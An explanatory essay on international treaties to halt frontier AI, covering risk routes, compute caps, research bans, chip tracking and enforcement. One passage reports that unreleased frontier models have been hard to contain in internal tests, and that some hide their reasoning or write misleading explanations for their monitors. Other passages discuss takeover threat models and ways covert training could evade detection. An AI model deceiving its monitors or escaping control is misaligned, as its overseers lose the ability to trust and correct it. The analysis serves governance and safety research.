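# Strong global coordination on AI as a safeguard against every route to catastrophe

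## What the claim says and how to test it

International restraint of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that states should agree on binding limits to how capable AI may become, check that everyone complies, and stop anyone who doesn't. Most supporters favor it because they worry that an AI system nobody can control might disempower or kill humanity. Many also claim, more broadly, that the same regime would lower the danger of war over AI, of terrorists armed with it, and of societies slowly handing everything over to it. If they are right, a single regime would provide protection that would otherwise require many separate safety measures.

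*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes close to stating the claim. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare four possible futures by how much of each of four dangers remains. In one, the world builds the means to halt AI development and then uses them. They rate the remaining danger in that future "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, and "mid" for bad lock-in (a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, that nobody can later undo). None of the other three futures has more than one "low" rating. The ratings are their own judgments and apply to a halt that is already in place. The same table lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

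The idea has support outside MIRI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay the most powerful AI until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's position is that people can't prevent such AI from arriving but can slow it down until the world is ready.

### What a regime would restrain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a draft treaty that aims to prevent superintelligence by limiting frontier AI. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because they expect that automation to start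 a feedback loop that leads to superintelligence in months or a few years.

Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Scher and colleagues would forbid large training runs but let people keep using existing AI. A cap on training does not limit what people can do with models they can already run.

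### Four routes to catastrophe

A route to catastrophe is one causal path by which AI could kill or permanently disempower very many people. Researchers classify these paths differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several earlier lists. Most include misuse and some version of rogue AI, but they differ on accidents, races and "structural" or "systemic" harm. Four routes cover most cases.

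The first is takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Engineers reward behaviour they like rather than writing a model's goals by hand, and training produces whatever internal machinery yields that behaviour. Scher and colleagues suggest that a capable enough system with the wrong goals might remove humans deliberately, to prevent them from building competitors, or wipe them out as a side effect of pursuing something else.

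AI could lead to a catastrophic war even if no AI system is misaligned. If one state seems likely to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, its rivals have a reason to strike before it does. Even without a war, an arms race leaves less time for safety work, which makes an AI takeover more likely.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI as a tool, for example to design a biological weapon or attack computer networks on a large scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the 2040 scenario, ranks misuse by weak actors last among five problems in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks it is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, because offence may beat defence there.

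Gradual disempowerment differs from the other routes because it has no attacker and no single decisive moment. Companies and governments replace people with AI one decision at a time, each time for a sensible reason, and people lose the leverage they had when their work was needed. Kokotajlo points out that a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to care what they want. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists the gradual displacement of humans from decision-making alongside war, global tyranny and rogue superintelligence, and concludes that managing them will probably take significant cooperation between rival AI powers.

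Kokotajlo, like Barnett and Scher, counts concentration of power as a separate danger. It falls under misuse when a ruler or company uses AI to seize control, and under gradual disempowerment when control gradually passes to a few people or companies without anyone seizing it.

### Why a defeater for every route would be worth so much

A defeater is a development that would block a route to catastrophe. A vaccine platform that could stop any engineered virus within weeks would block much of the misuse route but would not prevent AI takeover or war. A reliable method of alignment, meaning a way to give AI the goals its makers intend, would block the takeover route, but it might also give a dictator a more obedient army.

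Suppose four routes to catastrophe carry a 5% risk each. Raising the chance of a complete defeater for one route by ten percentage points lowers total risk by half a point. If the defeater works against all four, the same increase lowers total risk by two points. People can also support it without agreeing on which route is the real danger, and they may never agree on that. Scher and colleagues argue that someone who thinks misalignment is nonsense may still support a halt because of misuse, unemployment or unstable relations between great powers.

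The drawback is that a safeguard for everything is also a single point of failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the problem with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai are writing about techniques for aligning AI, but the same reasoning applies to a treaty. A world that relied on one treaty against all four routes, and neglected everything else, would face all four at once if the treaty collapsed.

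### What counts as strong coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from a symbolic summit to inspections of data centres. The claim is plausible only for strong coordination, which has to pass four tests.

Strong coordination requires states to take on legal duties that they can't drop whenever those duties become inconvenient. It also has to cover every actor capable of building what the rules forbid, because if only the cautious ones stop, the others will eventually build it. Each party must be able to verify that the others are complying without relying on their word. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the 2040 scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a deal between the United States and China should remain worth having even if each expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. Finally, somebody must be able and willing to stop violators, or at least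 to ensure that breaking the rules leaves them worse off.

Declarations fail all four. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in late 2025 tens of thousands signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support. Such statements may shift opinion and might one day lead to a treaty, but they don't require any laboratory to change its plans. Voluntary commitments by companies go a bit further, since a company that promises to test its models can be embarrassed if it doesn't. But it can still withdraw the promise, and competitors that never made one aren't bound by it.

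A regime can also pass some tests and fail others. A binding treaty between two countries, even with excellent inspections, fails on coverage if a third country can build the forbidden system.

### The cultural plateau

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. It then describes four main ways humanity might survive because one of the premises is false, including a successful ban.

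In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. The ban could range from stopping AI just below human level to outlawing machine learning or even programming languages. In the other two stories, AI does become extremely powerful, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do (oversight).

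The authors treat these stories as layers in a "Swiss cheese" model, a picture that comes from research on accidents. Every layer has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. P(doom), the probability that humanity doesn't survive, is then a product:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that failure) × P(alignment fails, given both failures) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

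"Doom" here includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as well as literal extinction. The authors try out the formula on several imaginary people, who give each layer the following chances of success if the layers before it have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
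| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

A sixth character, unsure whether each layer has a 5% or a 25% chance of working, should end up with a P(doom) between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues print 24% for the lower end, which is what five layers would give.) These inputs are assumed rather than measured, and they show how fast modest disagreements multiply. Cappelen and colleagues still reject the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonable and conclude that P(doom) is at least 5%. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to get below 5%.

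The cultural plateau fan has more confidence in a ban than in any other safeguard, but gives it only a 30% chance of success. Even so, that chance lowers the fan's P(doom) from 68% to 48%.

However, the multiplication must use the chance that alignment succeeds in a world where the ban has already failed, and success may be less likely there than on average. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", meaning what must be given up to make a system safe, as something that could defeat many techniques at once. They give a rule to build only 2010-level AI as an example of a tax nobody would accept. Competition fierce enough to wreck a ban would probably also push developers to skimp on alignment.

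A bigger problem is that the model cannot show whether a ban would stop every kind of catastrophe, because it defines a cultural plateau as a ban that keeps AI from posing an existential threat at any point over a few thousand years. A treaty that prevented takeover for three decades and then lapsed would not count, and neither would one that prevented takeover but left some group able to end humanity with an engineered virus. The 30% therefore has to cover both the chance that humanity adopts a ban and the chance that the ban works. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the obstacles to a ban and the ways one might come about, but they say they set aside how the destruction happens, whether by military weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. That is a fair choice for their purposes, but it means they never test the ban against each route.

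### A formula for what a regime is worth

Testing it that way requires pulling apart two questions that the cultural plateau runs together: how likely a regime is, and how much risk it would leave. Let p be the probability that a strong regime comes into being and lasts long enough to matter. Then:

overall risk = p × (risk with the regime) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

The total risk under the regime is the sum of the parts of each route's original risk that the regime fails to remove.

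The following numbers are purely illustrative. Four mutually exclusive routes carry a risk of 5% each, which makes 20% in total without a regime.

| Route | Risk without regime | Share removed | Risk with regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| War | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Misuse | 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| Total | 20% | | 10.5% |

On these numbers, the regime nearly eliminates takeover but leaves more than half of the total risk. That 10.5% risk applies only if the regime exists. With p at 10%, overall risk is 0.1 × 10.5% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 19%, roughly one percentage point below the 20% risk without the regime.

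Improving a regime's design does little to reduce overall risk if the regime has only a 10% chance of being established. At that probability, even a regime that removed every route to catastrophe would lower the risk only to 18%. The leaky regime in the table would lower it to about 15% if it had a 50% chance of being established.

The formula simplifies a good deal. In reality the routes overlap, since an act of misuse can start a war. A regime may also create dangers that belong in the "with" column. Scher and colleagues concede that their regime opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the current course does. A failed attempt at a treaty could also leave the world better or worse off than no attempt.

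Some published estimates roughly fit the formula. Kokotajlo's team gives its US–China deal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the deal. Under current race conditions, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not. If that means a risk of at least 50%, the lowest overall risk is between 43% and 48%, depending on the chance of a deal. The deal would cut the danger by more than two thirds, but it lowers the overall risk by only a few points because it probably won't happen. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a takeover risk of 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Those figures can't be used directly as the formula's risks with and without coordination, since his intermediate plans have companies doing serious safety work without any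 treaty. They also cover only takeover, the route for which the case for restraint is strongest.

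## What a prohibition on frontier development would forbid

A prohibition would bar everyone from developing AI beyond a set limit. The most detailed published plan for one is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI released in November 2025. Its opening article forbids states to build superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. That rule can't do much alone, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence. The rest of the draft therefore limits things inspectors can count, mainly arithmetic operations and computer chips. It treats anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

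### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP and allow training with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.

Between those two limits, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. A technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees something worrying.

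The upper limit would push new training back to well below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 had passed 10^25, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly as a buffer, because they expect better algorithms to get more out of each operation.

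Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP, since otherwise a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely. The technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exempted run could exceed even the 10^24 FLOP limit under supervision.

The chip rule measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor. Owners of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have 120 days to place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, a cluster of that capacity would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, so a small laboratory could do a permitted run on unmonitored chips. The same cluster would need two years to perform 10^24 operations,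 which would make a forbidden run impractically slow.

Companies would still own the chips in monitored facilities and could use them to run existing services such as ChatGPT. If inspectors couldn't determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern all this by consensus. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same training limits but gives control to a new international agency with a 15-member council. It also lets a developer go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days, whereas the November draft requires explicit approval.

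### Earlier caps and conditional treaties

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty in 2023, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It also sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21, and requires states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. It has no article restricting research on algorithms. It is stricter than MIRI's draft in one respect, since it forbids states to let anyone possess or use models above the cap, as well as develop them. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale.

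A conditional treaty lets developers continue until someone finds a reason to stop them. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose that governments audit every model above a compute threshold, both during and after training. If AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) judge the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development pauses. The institutes would also set the compute threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in the proposals the paper reviews.

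This would sacrifice much less than a ban if most models are safe, and it might be easier to negotiate. But it depends on tests that can show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that Britain's own institute says its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and they want to stop before a dangerous model exists.

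The conditional treaty isn't meant to block every route to catastrophe either. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield and Barten work, says the proposal addresses loss of control and leaves gradual disempowerment and other dangers out of scope.

### Why a compute cap erodes

A cap on compute limits capability only for as long as a given amount of compute buys the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall at the same rate:

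cap after t years = 10^24 ÷ 3^t

The table applies this to the draft's numbers. The last column gives the largest unmonitored cluster that would still need two years for the forbidden run.

| Years after signing | Cap that holds capability constant (FLOP) | Time 16 H100s need to reach it | Cluster that would need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
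| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 H100s |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 H100s |

The draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission, and the cap would reach that level after a little over four years. By then, a run that took two years on unmonitored chips when the treaty was signed would take a week.

Lowering the chip limit instead would help only briefly. After two and a half years, the permitted cluster would shrink to a single H100. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers a year or two later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

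The need to lower the cap every year also creates a political problem. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block the reduction in any year.

The threefold rate might not persist under a cap. It comes from a period when companies were running bigger experiments every year, which a cap would end. If some improvements only show up in large experiments, progress would slow. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The regime might have no warning of another such invention.

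### The case for and against restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting halt has to restrict research as well as training. Their draft covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or spread its training across many small sites. It also covers improvements to AI chips and their manufacture, because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

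Besides gradual progress and sudden jumps, they worry about approaches other than deep learning, the method behind current AI. Some of those approaches might need so little compute that a regime built around chips would be unlikely to detect them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". One good reason for this view is that the boundary is vague. Under the draft, officials must decide whether a better training method would "significantly" increase capabilities, often before anyone has tried it on a large scale, and they can move the boundary later. A cautious university might well drop any research close to the boundary.

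A ban could also hinder alignment research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too, so the same paper could count as safety work or as forbidden progress. If a halt is meant to give alignment researchers time, a badly drawn ban would waste some of that time.

A ban on publishing and teaching also restricts speech. The closest American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Enforcing the AI ban would involve tracking researchers' jobs and having American and Chinese officials interview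 them.

Finally, a ban would be least effective where it matters most, against entirely new approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to plausibly follow. But Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could develop an entirely new approach, and it is hard to see how anyone would catch such a group.

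Even so, a partly effective ban could help a lot. If it slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the cap would take more than eleven years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22, instead of four. The longer the halt is supposed to last, the more a regime needs the ban. A two-year pause could probably work with a low cap and a couple of reductions, without policing what scientists publish. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and by their own figures a compute cap alone can't provide that.

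### What a treaty signed in late 2026 would have to add

Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that progress could undermine it. They assumed that the dangerous models hadn't been trained yet. They say a regime has to control inference as well as training once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running or could substantially automate AI research. As of August 2025, they didn't think existing models could obviously contribute much to AI research.

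That is harder to say now. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If so, a training cap wouldn't restrict the source of much of the recent speed-up.

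The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate measures how much AI speeds up research at a company full of human researchers, which requires less of AI than doing the research alone. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

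METR measured benchmark scores, not algorithmic efficiency. But if efficiency were also improving at twice the old pace, it would rise ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the cap would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about two years. Even at the old pace, the cap would have to be roughly 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP today to match the level of capability it represented in August 2025.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, told her that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future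 frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

A treaty that only stopped new training would leave existing models in place. The draft's testing article covers models trained under the agreement, so a powerful model finished the week before signing could fall outside it. A treaty signed now would need a register of the strongest existing models, a right to test them, and rules for storing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

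Weights are much harder to account for than chips, because they are files that anyone with access can copy. An inspector who watches a company delete a model still can't prove that nobody kept a copy. Monitoring chips would still help, since a very large model needs a lot of hardware to run. It would help less with models small enough to run below the 16-chip limit, as some open-weight models already can.

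The regime would then have to decide what companies may do with these models internally. Rules triggered by a public release wouldn't apply to a model used only inside the company, although that is where it could do most to speed up AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." China would have little reason to sign a treaty that froze training but let companies go on using their unreleased models, because two American companies would keep sole use of some of the most capable AI in the world.

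Inference is the hardest part. The draft suggests that inspectors could separate inference from training by slowing the connections between chips, because training needs far more communication between them. That method can't distinguish a model answering customers' questions from one designing a better training algorithm, since both are inference. To enforce the research ban against AI researchers as well as human ones, somebody would have to monitor what the models are working on. Companies already screen for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough that screening is. They warn that monitoring might become impossible as models improve.

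A blunter solution would be to forbid running the strongest models at all, as Miotti and Wasil's text would have done. Inspectors would then only have to check whether those models were running, not what they were being used for. But the regime would have to take away AI that people and companies already rely on, which MIRI's draft was designed to avoid.

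## How violations would be detected and stopped

A ban helps only if somebody notices violations early enough to stop them. Because the draft treaty limits compute, detecting violations mostly means keeping track of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this into three jobs: finding existing chips, following new ones from the factory, and checking that monitored chips aren't being used for anything forbidden. They reviewed eight proposals and found more attention to monitored chips than to hidden ones, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute limit falls.

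### Finding existing chips

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, officials would begin the search by comparing chip owners' declarations with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

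You can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Sales records also miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Large data centres are easy to spot because of their power use and heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one independent tool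 among several.

The table shows how visible a cluster of each size is, how long it would need for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, and when officials are expected to have registered all clusters above that size. The last two figures come from the draft treaty.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration | Chance of spotting it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very good |
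| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Good, unless somebody hides it |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 | Poor |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | Day 100 | Very poor |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 | Very poor |

(The draft's legal deadline is 120 days for all of them, so its authors apparently expect some owners to miss it.)

The 1,000-chip row is the worrying one because a cluster too small to spot reliably from outside could break the cap in less than two weeks. Satellites and power meters can't enforce a limit that low, so the regime would have to rely on information from people. Building and running a data centre involves engineers, suppliers and maintenance workers, any of whom might reveal a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human intelligence, which includes spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews, as feasible in under a year.

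The draft also allows challenge inspections, in which a country has 24 hours to open a suspected site. Each country would face at most 20 a year. But the council must approve every inspection, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one.

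### Tracking new chips

New chips are much easier to follow, because so few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, guesses that about three factories make the main processors for all of the world's AI chips. Inspectors could follow every chip from there to a monitored data centre. Under the draft, production would halt wherever they couldn't. But the plan requires China to let inspectors into its growing chip industry.

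If the tracking works, the search for hidden chips is mostly a one-time job. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a secret stock that nobody could replenish would gradually wear out. Better algorithms would counteract this by letting each remaining chip accomplish more.

### How large a covert project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They cap the largest possible hidden cluster at roughly a million chips, which is about how many would remain unaccounted for. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

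Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 300 times the cap. So the regime can't guarantee that nobody will train a forbidden model, but it can keep violators small, since 100,000 chips would be only about 0.5% of the world's stock. A project that size could run far fewer experiments than today's leading companies and would probably advance slowly. The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption in one branch of its 2040 scenario, where a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million.

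Estimates of how soon anyone would notice a violation are vague. Scher and colleagues think officials could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but a hidden one could take much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with 500,000 H100s would very likely be discovered, but its scenario relies on better lie detectors and monitoring technology to make governments very confident, by 2040, that no such project exists. If a country started building openly, other countries might have little warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

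Detection will also get harder if chips keep getting more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that chips' performance per watt rises 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, close to the point where satellite images stop being reliable. This is a good argument for the draft's ban on designing more efficient chips.

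### Checking what monitored chips are doing

Nuclear inspectors can look for radioactive material. In an AI data centre, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. They would have to monitor the chips while they run or reconstruct afterwards what the chips computed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large data centres. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could use these with relatively little preparation, though it's unclear how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The other three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips,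 and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure.

Researchers made some progress on detecting hidden AI training in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses counters already built into chips to tell training from inference, and tests them against operators who try to deceive the system. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has declared as inference. The most effective disguise it tested escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and nearly doubled the compute that training needed. Large training runs last for weeks or months, so staying hidden throughout would presumably be harder.

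*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check an operator's declarations against the electric current that feeds a chip. Its measurements come from only one chip model, the Nvidia H200, so the method is still far from ready for inspectors to install across a country.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require monitoring hardware in every data centre and a shared facility that both sides trust to analyse the results without exposing secrets. Until then, states could post inspectors and cameras on site and switch off any chips that the inspectors can't confirm are following the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. It could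 also be very disruptive, since people would lose useful AI services whenever the inspectors weren't satisfied.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that the rules the United States and China negotiate will depend largely on what they can verify.

### Checking a research ban

Research leaves fewer traces than a data centre. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with a research ban, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. Both can already be used. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy that scheme, and the draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But whistleblowers in authoritarian states would have to leave the country with their families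 before asylum could help them.

Companies that used to build frontier models would face closer checks. Scher suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors at American nuclear plants, and AI systems that screen a company's code and alert a human only when something looks wrong. Inspectors would also review the code of permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. A group that secretly discovered a better algorithm would then struggle to use it on any large monitored cluster without revealing it, but could still use it on hidden chips.

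The small number of experts makes it more feasible to detect and stop violations. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research, and a secret project would have to recruit from that group. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

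If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, even the 10% figure would extend the time the compute cap takes to erode from four years to about 42. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. A state running a secret programme also wouldn't prosecute its own scientists.

Automated research would remove much of this advantage. Today a covert project needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the research, it will need only chips. Anyone with a capable model can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and the copies don't expose the project by changing jobs or talking to friends. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore a problem for verification as well as for the compute cap. The only mitigating factor Scher offers is that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and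 moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

Small experiments are hard to catch even without automation. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft lets people own twice that capacity without monitoring. Researchers would still need bigger tests to learn which ideas work at scale, and those would be easier to detect.

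### From diplomacy to force

If inspectors find a possible violation, the accused state has 36 hours under the draft to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes.

Diplomacy takes little effort and could clear up honest misunderstandings with any country, but it can't settle a serious dispute with a great power. The United States and China both have vetoes in the UN Security Council, and each could also veto a ruling against itself by the draft's council. If one accused the other, the accuser would have to act without the council's backing. The draft allows this and has the council review the action afterwards, but the same vetoes would apply to that review.

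Sanctions have a mixed record even against weaker states. The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, which suggests that the sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Cutting off trade with the United States or China would also seriously harm the countries that imposed the sanctions, and they probably wouldn't keep them up for years.

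Export controls would be devastating for a country that has to import all its AI chips. They would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and weaker still against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. They would also take effect slowly, since the chips a country already has would keep running.

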